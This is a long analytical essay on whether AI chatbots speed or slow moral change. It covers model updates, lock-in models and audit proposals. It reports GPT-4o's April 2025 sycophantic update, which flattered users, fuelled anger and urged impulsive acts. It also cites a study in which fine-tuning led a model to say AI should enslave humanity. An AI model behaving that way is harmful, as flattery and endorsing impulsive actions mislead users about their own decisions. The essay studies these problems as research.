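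An answer that sets out several views helps error correction most directly, because it tells people that others live differently. Even if everyone receives the same answer, they still learn the alternatives. According to Dhingra, current models already tend to answer this way, and their answers vary less from one another as a result. But balance is hard to achieve, since even the neutral chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested shifted people's priorities.

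Answering from a perspective the user requests would do more to preserve separate communities, if models did it accurately. Russo and colleagues told models to answer as people of various ages and genders, and in another version also gave them estimates of political leaning. The models matched human verdicts slightly less well than the best models did without such instructions. Sourati and colleagues report that when models answer on behalf of a group, they often reproduce only its average view, and sometimes an outsider's stereotype of it. A Muslim user who asks for a Muslim view might therefore get a more generic version of Islam than the one she knows from her mosque.

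A model could avoid giving everyone the same verdict by matching the spread of opinion in a population. If 70% of people find an act acceptable, the model could say so 70% of the time. Two people who asked about the same dilemma would then get the same verdict with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, rather than every time. Russo and colleagues tried something similar. For each kind of dilemma, they sampled a set of values from those that Reddit commenters tended to mention and told the model to reason from them. By their measures, this brought the models 64.3% closer to people and increased the variety of values by 13.1%. However, because this approach preserves disagreement by chance, someone who asks the same question twice may get opposite answers. Their version also reproduces the opinions of Reddit commenters, who don't represent any particular society.

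Other researchers have tried to fix the training data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced a sampling method that helped standard training pick up preferences that differ between people. The project used it to build a large multilingual dataset of people's choices between answers and their explanations. Gathering such data takes many raters in many places. Even when a model has learned what different people prefer, developers still need a rule for deciding whose preference it should follow.

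Joel Leibo and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the rule could come from communities. Different groups can each have coherent norms, and AI systems could follow the norms of the group they serve without expecting everyone to agree eventually. Of these proposals, this one is closest to what the traditionalist wants, because it would keep variation between groups as well as between individuals.

Representing different moral views fairly conflicts with training models to reliably refuse to help with serious harm. Dhingra points out that safety requires uniform behaviour while fair representation requires variety, so improving one can damage the other. The conflict is sharpest when a community's norm harms some of its members. If the prevailing norm lets a husband beat his wife, a model that follows it would support him, even though she may belong to the same community and wants him to stop.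 A model that condemns the beating everywhere would protect her better, but its developer would have chosen one standard for every community.

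## When a model update changes moral advice for everyone at once

A developer can later change the moral standard it chose for its chatbot. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in the model's first year. An update replaces one version of a model with another, and most users don't choose when it happens. If the new version treats a moral question differently, someone who asks in May may get different advice from someone who asked in April.

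### How developers make an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is updated. For each update, developers repeat the later stage of training, which uses ratings and examples of ideal answers. They score the model's answers on several measures called reward signals and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. Developers usually test many small changes separately and then combine them into one new version.

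Before release, the company runs automated tests, and expert staff talk with the new version. Safety tests can block a launch. A small number of users then get the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. If the results look good, the company switches everyone over.

A company can change a moral default on purpose by rewriting its specification, choosing different ideal answers or giving a reward signal more weight. Anthropic's published approach has changed. In its early method from 2022, described by Tomašev and colleagues, a model criticised and revised its own answers against a charter of principles. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 also discusses when to rely on rules and when on judgment, and says that rules "fail to anticipate every situation". Judgment can adapt to new cases, but outsiders can trace changes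 in it less easily than changes to a published rule, which anyone can see. Two versions of a model trained on the same sentence about good judgment may weigh a daughter's career against her father's care differently.

Developers can also change a default by accident, because training a model on one subject can alter its behaviour on others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them about other things, such as whether they would take more resources than a task needed. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, one model gave acceptable answers 30 percentage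 points less often than after training on correct advice alone.

That shift appeared when the model answered immediately, but its answers hardly changed when it reasoned step by step first, so a company that tested only the reasoning mode would have missed it. Kaplan caused these shifts deliberately and did not test any company's updates.

### Generations, laws and clergy

Norms often change as young people with new views replace old people. Suppose adulthood lasts from 18 to 80, every age group is the same size, and only new adults adopt a new norm. New adults then replace 1 adult in 62 each year, and the norm takes 31 years to reach half of all adults. In April 2025, OpenAI switched ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o over two days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time, and by September 2026 the company's figure was 1.2 billion. These speeds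 are not directly comparable, because an update changes the advice people get, which they may not follow.

A law can also take effect everywhere on one day, as Prohibition did, but people can read it beforehand and local courts can soften it. A papal encyclical such as *Casti Connubii* addresses Catholics everywhere at once, though many hear about it from a priest who can stress some parts and skip others. A chatbot's new default reaches users with no local judge or priest in between, and sometimes with no announcement. The company can also withdraw it much more easily, as long as it still has the old model.

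### The same questions, put to successive versions

Moral answers change much more between some model versions than others. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) used short moral scenarios to compare models on six platforms and found mostly stable profiles, with a few exceptions. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found less stability with dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. Across three successive versions of Google's small Gemma model, the distance from human judgments rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then to 2.0. Closed models changed less, but newer versions were not consistently closer to human judgments.

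Studies of political opinions, which overlap with moral ones, have found that newer GPT models lean less to the left. *“Turning right”?* (2025) ran more than 3,000 tests on several versions of ChatGPT. Hedrih (2025) reports in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* that the newer versions had moved noticeably to the right but were still on the libertarian left. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) found a similar shift in 4,000 answers from GPT models. Neither result shows whether OpenAI intended the shift.

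To judge how much an update changed a chatbot's answers, we need to know how much they vary without one. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) provides a baseline by asking several chatbots the same questions every day. Over 25 days, the scores that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models gave to presidential actions moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which those models differed from other models on any one day. Drift in the chatbot from the French company Mistral rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, more than the Gemini and Claude models differed from other models, mostly because of a single change to Mistral's system in the middle of the month.

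Some models change while keeping the same name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examined models' tendencies to favour "yes" or "no" in moral questions. In one model, a component of this tendency halved over seven weeks while another stayed the same to three decimal places. The model's identifier had not changed, and the researchers found no notice of the change. For comparison, Claude models gave the same answer 97.5 to 98.8% of the time when asked again two to four weeks later. Kaplan also cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

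The wording of a question can affect a model's moral advice more than an update does. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o approved of switching the trolley in 14% of its answers to the original prompt, and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. With two other wordings, it approved in 99 to 100% of its answers. It never approved in the footbridge case under any of the wordings. If researchers had changed the prompt between model versions, the shift from 14% to 100% would have looked like a large change in the model's moral views. To show that an update caused a change, researchers have to ask each model version the same questions several times, preferably in several wordings.

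### What users wrote before and after updates

Changed answers matter most if they change users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for signs of this in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website offering OpenAI's models. The researchers suspected that models learn popular ideas from users and feed them back, so that each update narrows what users talk about. (They also prove, in an idealised model, that strong enough mutual trust between users and an AI locks in false beliefs.)

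They used AI models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Most of their tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts and asks how large a branch contains both:

D = 1 − log(average of T / B) / log T

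Here *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *B* is the number in the smallest branch that contains the pair. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if the smallest branch containing each pair has 100 concepts, *T* / *B* is 100 and the diversity is 0.5. The diversity would be 1 if the smallest branch for every pair were the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts were identical.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether updates reduced diversity by using a regression kink design, which checks whether the slope of a trend changes on a particular date. Suppose diversity has been falling by 0.01 a month and begins to fall by 0.03 a month on the day of a version switch. A slow cause, such as a growing share of students among the users, would change the slope gradually, so a sudden change on that day suggests that the switch contributed.

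On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches the researchers could test. On other measures, the results were broadly similar for the GPT-4 switch and the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, but mixed for the later GPT-3.5 Turbo switch. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to see whether diversity was lower after each further update, controlling for each person's identity, language and other factors. The table gives the *p*-values for the later GPT-3.5 Turbo switch and for these heavy users.

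| Measure of diversity | Later GPT-3.5 Turbo switch | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure, moral, political and religious concepts | Fell (below 0.05) | Fell (0.07) |
| Main measure, all conversations | Fell (below 0.05) | Fell (0.50) |
| Main measure, templated messages removed | Fell (0.15) | Fell (0.35) |
| Depth in the tree | Fell (0.41) | Fell (0.98) |
| Spread across topics | Rose (0.06) | Fell (0.035) |
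| Differences between conversations | Fell (0.63) | Fell (0.030) |

All six results for heavy users are in the same direction, but only two are significant, and neither is for the main measure. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce two or more significant results about 3% of the time, but they use overlapping data, so the true figure is probably higher. Over the whole period, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

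Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else could have changed at the same time as the model. Even if the switches did cause the drops, a new version differs from the old one in many ways, so the study can't show that feedback from users' own ideas was the reason. The measure also counts subjects rather than opinions, so if more people ask about euthanasia after an update, measured diversity may fall even if they are evenly split on it. The researchers want AI companies to run randomised trials and suggest that outsiders could run smaller ones with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

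### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of an update giving many people the same bad advice is a new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it was excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It might have told a user who was furious with her sister that she was right to break off contact.

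OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The increase in flattery was an accident in the sense that it contradicted the company's published rules. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that the Model Spec had a whole section against sycophancy.

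Before the release, some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. None of the automated tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

People then noticed the problem quickly. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of a chatbot that praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five or six days, far less time than it took to reverse any of the policies described earlier. But the rollback could not undo what people had already done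 on the chatbot's advice, such as breaking off contact with a sister.

### Whether anyone would notice a slower shift

Flattery was unusually easy to notice because users could compare the new version with the one they had used a week earlier, and most people recognise excessive praise. Suppose instead that a chatbot's advice favours family duty over personal plans in 50% of close dilemmas, and an update lowers this to 45%. Nobody could detect the change by asking a handful of such questions. A researcher would need about 1,560 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A company or university could easily collect that many, but only if someone thought to run the test.

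If ten updates each lower the figure by half a point, detecting the change from one version to the next takes about 157,000 answers per version, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the change. Detecting the full five-point drop from the original takes only 1,560, so a gradual shift is much easier to find if someone has kept the original model, or at least its answers to a fixed set of questions. Outsiders can collect those answers only until the company retires the model.

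Tests that average many traits can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no clear change in the overall score across seven traits, although two had fallen by about 16 and 18 points. A general safety score could similarly stay level while advice about marriage and advice about money shifted in different directions.

The A/B test might even favour a gradual moral shift. Users liked the flattering version at first, and they might well prefer a chatbot whose moral advice is slightly less demanding. Their ratings measure immediate satisfaction, so they are a poor guide to harm that appears years later.

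### A constitution as a point of attraction

A shift that reaches everyone can also be hard to see by comparing communities. In the extension of their model mentioned earlier, Tomašev and colleagues represent a developer's values as a fixed point, *C*, which they call a constitution value vector. Each assistant has a picture, *M*, of its user's values, *V*, and this picture changes according to

dM/dt = λ(V − M) + w(C − M)

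where *λ* is how fast the assistant learns about the user and *w* is how strongly the developer's values pull on it. The picture settles at an average of the two. If *λ* is four times *w*, it is 80% the user's values and 20% the developer's.

The assistant in turn pulls the user toward this mixture, so the user feels a constant pull toward *C*. Call the strength of that pull *k*, and let *l* be the strength with which experience pulls the user toward *E*, the values that best suit her circumstances. Without any influence from other people, she ends up at

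V = (lE + kC) / (l + k)

Suppose *k* and *l* are equal, *C* is 0, and two groups have best values of +1 and −1. The groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if no member of one ever meets a member of the other.

The paper keeps *C* fixed, but a model update can change it. If a company raises *C* from 0 to 0.4, the groups eventually settle at +0.7 and −0.3. Both have moved up by 0.2, so the gap between them is still 1. The first group is now closer to the values that suit it, and the second is further from the values that suit it. Someone who compared the two groups afterwards would find as much variation as before and no sign of the update, just as comparing two regions that adopted a norm in the same year cannot reveal its effect. To see what the update did, they would need to compare these groups with one that kept the old version.

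These numbers are arbitrary, and it is still uncertain whether chatbots have any lasting influence on real users. In the model, withdrawing the update quickly also prevents most of the shift, because users move toward the new point gradually.

### How simultaneous updates are

An update reaches users at different times. OpenAI's A/B test gave some users the April version early, and the main release took two days. The website behind the WildChat data usually switched to new versions some time after OpenAI released them. Other businesses that build on a model can also choose when to switch, as long as the old version remains available. But the model's behaviour may change even if a developer keeps the same model name, as the seven-week change in moral answers showed.

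Users of the same version don't all get the same answers. AIhub describes experiments in which a model's stated beliefs drifted as a conversation got longer, without any update. A person with months of saved conversations may therefore notice less change than a newcomer when the model is updated.

Competing companies also release updates on different dates, and a mistake by one doesn't affect the others' users. This protection weakens if the companies' models learn from each other. Tomašev and colleagues simulate two people who never meet but whose assistants train on each other's output. In the simulation, the assistants become similar to each other faster than they adapt to their own users. A bad default could then spread between products over several updates without any company planning it.

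The change is therefore simultaneous, to within a few days, for most users of one popular product. Calling it simultaneous across all AI products is an exaggeration, at least while companies train their models separately.

### Staged release, holdout groups and change logs

In a staged release, a company gives an update to a small share of users and waits before giving it to the rest. If OpenAI had given the April version to 1% of its 500 million weekly users for four weeks, about 5 million people would have used it before the complaints arrived, assuming a smaller group complained as quickly. But four weeks would not reveal a harm that takes a year to appear. Each stage has to last long enough for the harm the company is looking for to appear, and few companies would delay an update for years.

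A holdout group lets the company study an update for longer without delaying it for everyone else. The company keeps a random sample of users on the old version after the others have switched, and later compares the two groups. If an update raised support for a norm from 50% to 52%, surveys of about 9,800 people in each group would usually detect the change. At ChatGPT's size in 2025, a holdout group of that size would be about 1 user in 50,000. This would make an ordinary update the kind of randomised trial that Qiu and colleagues want.

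A holdout group has drawbacks. The company has to keep an old model running, and the people who use it may miss real improvements. As in the field experiment suggested earlier, they would have to consent, and many would rather not share their moral views with the company. If the company chose individuals at random, it would also miss harms that depend on what neighbours do, because people in the holdout group live among people with the new version. It could instead keep whole towns on the old model, but it would need many towns to separate the effect of the update from local differences.

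What the company measures matters as much as how long it waits. The A/B test for the April update had a comparison group but was still misleading, because it measured what users liked. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would be willing to block a launch over behaviour problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good, and that it might let volunteers try some versions before release.

A public change log takes much less work. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes gave too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations. This would help people who notice something odd work out when it began. But a company can only announce the changes it knows about. A log of changes to the Model Spec would not have helped in April 2025, because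 the problem was that the model violated the existing Spec.

A more useful log would include each version's answers to a fixed set of moral questions, with the reasoning mode on and off, and how much those answers vary across identical runs. Outsiders could then compare a new version with one from years earlier, even if the company had retired the older one. Developers might train their models to do well on questions they knew in advance, so an independent group would also need to keep some questions secret.

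## Whether AI speeds moral change or holds it back

Most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots as a source of new norms. But developers build chatbots from text people wrote in the past and from past human ratings. If chatbots mainly return those older values to their users, AI slows moral change, and premise 3 of the traditionalist argument is wrong about the direction of AI's effect. That would only partly reassure a traditionalist, because when moral change is slower, people also take longer to abandon a norm that has turned out badly.

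### Old text and old values

Before ChatGPT was released, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a language model could fix the values of one moment in place while society moved on. It also credits Bender and colleagues with the point that social movements often try to change the words people use, and a model that keeps producing the old words could get in their way. *Mind the Gap* (2021) likewise pointed out that a model trained before a movement won wide support may describe that movement in outdated and biased language.

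*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes an extreme case, models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The phrase invited this, however, and another model continued a neutral opening with a birth notice.

Ordinary chatbots also learn from recent text, and developers then train them on ratings from people alive today. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) finds that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 match the latest wave of opinion surveys better than earlier waves, and suggests these raters as one reason. The moral leanings described earlier are also hard to explain as a simple return to the past, since most models give loyalty and authority less weight than Americans do.

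*ChronoCulture* (2026) gives less clear results. It compared models' undated predictions of how people in various countries would answer survey questions with the real answers from different years. The newest survey was the most common match, but for every model more than half of the predictions matched an earlier one. This may reflect a bias toward the past, or only difficulty distinguishing between years. If a survey asked a question in three years, a model that picked a year at random would match one of the two earlier years two-thirds of the time. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, matched the newest year only slightly more often than chance. It also misjudged how the importance of religion had changed, underestimating the change in the United States, missing it in Australia, exaggerating it in South Korea and getting its direction wrong in India.

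### How a false belief could become fixed

A chatbot that reflected today's opinions perfectly could still hold back change if it made those opinions harder to revise. Qiu and colleagues show how this could happen with a model of one AI and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number, such as the share of childless people who will regret not having had children. At every step, each makes a new but imprecise observation. The users also tell the AI their current beliefs, and the AI combines them and reports the result to everyone. Users do not talk to each other.

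Each belief comes with a degree of confidence. The AI gives a user's stated confidence a weight of *λ*₁, and users give the AI's stated confidence a weight of *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it.

The user and the AI each treat the other's belief as independent evidence. Suppose a user tells the AI that about 30% of childless people will have regrets. The AI factors her estimate into its answer, and when she hears a figure near 30% she becomes more confident, even though that figure partly reflects her own estimate. She then tells the AI she is more confident, and it becomes more confident too.

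If every user's confidence rises by one unit, the AI adds up *N* − 1 reports at a weight of *λ*₁, and each user gives the total a weight of *λ*₂. The unit therefore returns to each user as

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, everyone's belief eventually settles on the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence in old observations grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a false number. This is lock-in, where a belief dominates and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

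With *N* = 101 there are 100 users, so the condition is 100 *λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1. Two weights of 0.1 put the group exactly at the threshold. At 0.11 each, the product is 1.21, and after 50 trips around the loop the group counts its first observations about 14,000 times. Each user's own observations, averaged without the AI, would still lead her to the truth, but she gives them almost no weight. (The theorem as printed refers to this private average, but the proof concerns the belief that includes the AI's report.)

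Qiu and colleagues caution that even a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might not cross the threshold, because people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. They note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI divides a fixed amount of trust equally among its users, *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is *λ*₂, however many users there are. Lock-in then requires users to give the AI more than full weight (*λ*₂ > 1). The condition is similar for a single user with a private assistant, where *N* is 2 and *λ*₁*λ*₂ must exceed 1.

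Like the diversity prediction theorem, the model applies only to questions that have a correct answer. It leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users, both of which Qiu and colleagues expect to work against lock-in. The belief that becomes fixed could be recent or old, depending on what the early observations happened to suggest.

Developers might be able to train an AI not to count the same evidence twice. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on invented yes-or-no questions where each report had a label showing whether it contained a new observation or repeated an old one. After eight repetitions of the same evidence, these models' answers had drifted about 90% less than those of models with ordinary training, and the specially trained models still responded to new evidence.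 Real conversations lack those labels. For example, a user who says that parents should not let children play alone rarely mentions that she heard it from a chatbot.

### A simulated group that agrees with itself

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions on one of four topics taken from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an authority and revised their views. The authority was another copy of GPT-4.1-Nano that had read the agents' opinions, though the instructions described it as an expert.

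The agents' opinion on each of the four topics ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposed views. One topic was whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she did not retire. On this topic, the agents began in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were clustered around 0.9.

The instructions made some of this agreement likely, because they required the authority to pick one of the existing opinions and agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. Lock-in differs from ordinary agreement in that the group resists new evidence, but the simulation introduced no new evidence and so could not test for that resistance. The records of real ChatGPT conversations discussed in the previous section only weakly support the same idea.

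Opinion in the group did shift a long way before it settled, though. Some agents who had feared that a shrinking workforce would damage innovation came to believe that a well-managed decline would benefit future generations.

### Lagging behind changing conditions

An assistant can also hold its user back without any false belief, just by remembering her as she used to be. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant's pull disappears if conditions stay the same, because its picture of the user's values catches up with her. If conditions keep changing, that picture is always out of date and keeps pulling her back. Once everything settles into a steady pace, the distance between her values and the ones that would suit her is

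lag = (α + λ) / (λ · w_learn) × v

Here *v* is the speed at which the best values change, *α* is the strength of the assistant's influence, *λ* is how fast it learns about her (unrelated to *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ above), and *w*_learn is how fast she learns from experience. The paper's default values are 0.1 for both *α* and *λ* and 0.05 for *w*_learn, which give a lag of 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 steps of change. With no AI influence (*α* = 0), the lag is 20 steps.

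The assistant's picture trails the user by 10 steps (1/*λ*). When she is 40 steps behind, experience moves her forward by 0.05 × 40 = 2 steps' worth of change in each step, and the assistant pulls her back by 0.1 × 10 = 1. She advances by 1, which is just enough to keep pace. Without the assistant she stays only 20 steps behind, because experience then moves her forward by 0.05 × 20 = 1.

These settings are illustrative, and a step could stand for a week or a year. The basic model cannot produce acceleration because the assistant draws only on its user's past, whereas a real chatbot can tell someone about a norm she has never come across. The population is also fixed, which leaves out young people replacing old ones.

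After a sudden change in conditions, the model's equations imply that the remaining gap takes about 14 steps to halve without AI, 32 when *α* is 0.1 and 89 when it is 0.5. Recovery is slow, but in the model by Qiu and colleagues the false belief never goes away. People may not notice that they need to recover, however. In the first model, a person's use of her assistant depends on how well it agrees with her, not on how well its values suit the world. She can therefore keep trusting an assistant that shares her outdated values, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

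If the assistant learns faster, the lag shrinks, falling from 40 steps to 24 when *λ* rises to 0.5. But *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an AI that learns from a whole population. In its model, each person starts with one private clue about a fixed truth, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of the people they listen to and with the AI's output. If a large group listens mostly to itself, its beliefs already count for too much, and an AI that updates quickly feeds them back into the population. When the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting people's beliefs in the training data reliably improve on having no AI, but above a certain speed hardly any do.

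The two results differ because new evidence keeps arriving in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, while in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues it all arrives at the start. Quick updates help an assistant follow one person through changing circumstances, but they do harm when the AI learns from a crowd that is already repeating it. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that separate AIs, each trained on a particular community or topic, improve learning even when they update quickly. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. This supports the traditionalist's preference for variation, though for a reason unrelated to tradition.

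### Double stagnation

The lag formula assumes that conditions change at the same speed whatever people think. In practice, schools, courts and employers change partly in response to public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues therefore let the environment respond to people's average values, with a strength of *κ*. The whole society then changes at a speed of

v = v₀ / (1 + (κ / w_learn) · (1 + α / λ))

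where *v*₀ is the speed at which outside forces such as technology would otherwise move it. Suppose that *κ* and *w*_learn are both 0.05. Without AI, institutions that wait for public opinion already cut the speed to half of *v*₀. With *α* and *λ* both at 0.1, it falls to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because the assistant slows its users and the users then slow their institutions.

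With responsive institutions, the gap between people and their environment in this example is 40 × 1/3, or about 13 steps at the original speed, compared with 40 if institutions ignored public opinion. Because the institutions had slowed down too, people would seem to be keeping up fairly well, and an observer could easily miss the slowdown.

Whether double stagnation is bad depends on which way outside forces are pushing a society. If they are pushing it toward a mistaken norm, slower change gives people more time to see the harm before they base laws on the norm. But once the harm is clear, slower change also delays the reversal.

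### Adaptive alignment and the missing target

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment as a remedy. The assistant's influence weakens when its user falls behind her conditions and returns to normal once she has caught up:

dα/dt = −η · α · d² + κ′(α₀ − α)

Here *d* is the distance between the user's values and the best ones, *η* is how quickly the assistant's influence weakens, *κ*′ is how quickly it recovers, and *α*₀ is its normal strength. In a simulation of a sudden change, weakening the influence lets the user adapt, while a fixed *α* of 0.8 holds her to obsolete values. But if the assistant's picture of her is still out of date when its influence returns, it pulls her back toward those values. To prevent this, the proposal also makes the assistant learn faster while *d* is large.

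To use adaptive alignment, a developer has to know *d*, and therefore which values are best, which the traditionalist doubts anyone can know in advance. Tomašev and colleagues concede that real systems would need substitute measures, and that a strong attachment to older values might protect people from some changes, such as the erosion of human rights. In 1927, someone who treated the US Supreme Court's opinion as the best guide to *d* would have concluded that opponents of compulsory sterilisation were lagging. Adaptive alignment would then have weakened those opponents' attachment to the older norm when that attachment was most useful.

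Direct evidence of harm would guide users better than prevailing opinion, but it often comes late, so they could overshoot, as in the earlier example of unsupervised play.

### Fast spread, then lock-in

AI could spread a new norm quickly and then hold it in place, because different parts of the same system can produce the two effects. A new moral default reaches most users of a product within days. Personal memory and training on users' messages can then reinforce whatever values people hold by that point.

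The extension with developer-set values from the previous section can illustrate this. Suppose a person's values start at 0, which is also where experience pulls her, and a company moves its default to 1. If both pulls have a strength of 0.05 and the assistant adopts the new default at once, she covers half of her eventual shift in about 7 steps and settles at 0.5. She stays there as long as the default remains at 1, even though experience keeps pulling her toward 0. Waiting would not close this gap between her values and 0, although it would close a gap caused only by the assistant's outdated memory if conditions stopped changing.

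A company can reverse a change to its chatbot's default behavior, as OpenAI did within days when its chatbot became too flattering. But most users had not yet got used to the flattery, and many disliked it. After years under a new norm, people may rate answers that agree with it more highly, and a company that trains on those ratings would then have a commercial reason to keep the default. By then, there may also be fewer communities with different norms to compare.

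For the traditionalist, this sequence is worse than speed alone because it combines fast adoption with slow reversal. It is also more speculative, because it requires defaults to have a lasting effect on users and the later feedback to be strong. The experiments described earlier barely support the first assumption, and the evidence for the second comes mainly from models and simulations. A good norm could spread and settle in the same way, and few people would object to that.

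AI could also speed up moral change for some people and slow it for others. A 19-year-old with no saved conversations gets the assistant's newest default views, while a 60-year-old's assistant can draw on years of her opinions and repeat them back to her. The average speed of change might then stay about the same while the generations' moral views grew further apart.

### Observations that would separate the possibilities

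Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by following people who use chatbots heavily and similar people who do not, ideally assigning them to the two groups at random. They should compare how a new norm spreads in each group and what happens to it after evidence against it appears.

| What to compare | If AI accelerates change | If AI holds change back | If AI spreads norms, then fixes them |
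|---|---|---|---|
| How soon users adopt a new norm, relative to non-users | Sooner | Later | Sooner |
| How soon they respond to later evidence against it | As soon or sooner | Later | Later |
| What happens when a company withdraws a default | Users soon move on | Little, since few had moved | Users mostly keep the norm |

The first row cannot distinguish acceleration from the full sequence, and nearly all the experiments described earlier measured only that kind of initial shift. A better test needs a norm that later reverses. Advice on babies' sleeping position would have been a good case, because people blamed parents first for using one position and later for using the other. If similar advice reverses again, researchers could check whether heavy chatbot users are quicker or slower than others to stop blaming parents who follow the new recommendation.

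Researchers can start saving chatbots' answers to moral questions now and compare them with later opinion surveys. If answers from 2026 resemble the surveys of 2030 more than those of 2026, chatbots were ahead of public opinion. That would not show that they caused the change, since they might only have reflected a trend early. A model trained only on old text could provide another reference point. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses one trained on English text from before 1930, along with 12 moral questions that were relevant then and still are. Asking current chatbots and the public the same questions every few years would show which was moving away from that model's answers faster.

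It may become harder to find a comparison group of people whom AI hasn't influenced. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that models already shape some human behaviour before anyone records it as human data. People who never use a chatbot still read articles written with one and take advice from friends who use one. If AI changes their norms too, comparing users with non-users will understate its effect, whether it speeds up moral change or slows it down.

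## How AI could reveal moral mistakes sooner

According to premise 4 of the traditionalist argument, AI speeds up the spread of mistaken norms more than it speeds up their detection and reversal. Critics of this premise can point to five ways AI might provide evidence of such mistakes sooner: searching records for harm, checking moral views for inconsistency, collecting testimony, simulating a norm's effects and helping groups deliberate. So far, researchers have mostly tested these tools on easier problems than detecting a mistaken norm.

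### Harm in records and complaints

Front sleeping killed babies for years partly because no hospital saw enough deaths to notice a pattern. Suppose half of all babies sleep on their fronts, and this multiplies the odds of sudden death by 2.93, the estimate given earlier. About 75% of the babies who die will then have slept on their fronts, compared with 50% if sleeping position made no difference. It takes roughly 30 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the Finnish rate of 0.41 deaths per 1,000 births, a hospital with 1,000 births a year would take about 73 years to see 30 deaths. A system that read the records of 73 such hospitals would see them in about a year.

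Ordinary statistics can reveal moral mistakes if someone has put the facts into a table. Language models could add evidence from free text, such as nurses' notes and letters of complaint. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* describes a test of a related skill. Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA models read the same texts as human annotators and judged whether each one involved harm, injustice, betrayal or another moral matter. On average, the models ranked in the top quarter of the annotators. But recognising a harm that someone has described is easier than discovering one that nobody has connected to its cause.

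Records also contain only what people thought worth writing down. If doctors in 1960 saw no reason to note a baby's sleeping position, a model could search every file in the country and find nothing about it. A wide search also produces false leads. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a search through 1,000 harmless customs would flag about 50, and researchers would have to study each of those properly.

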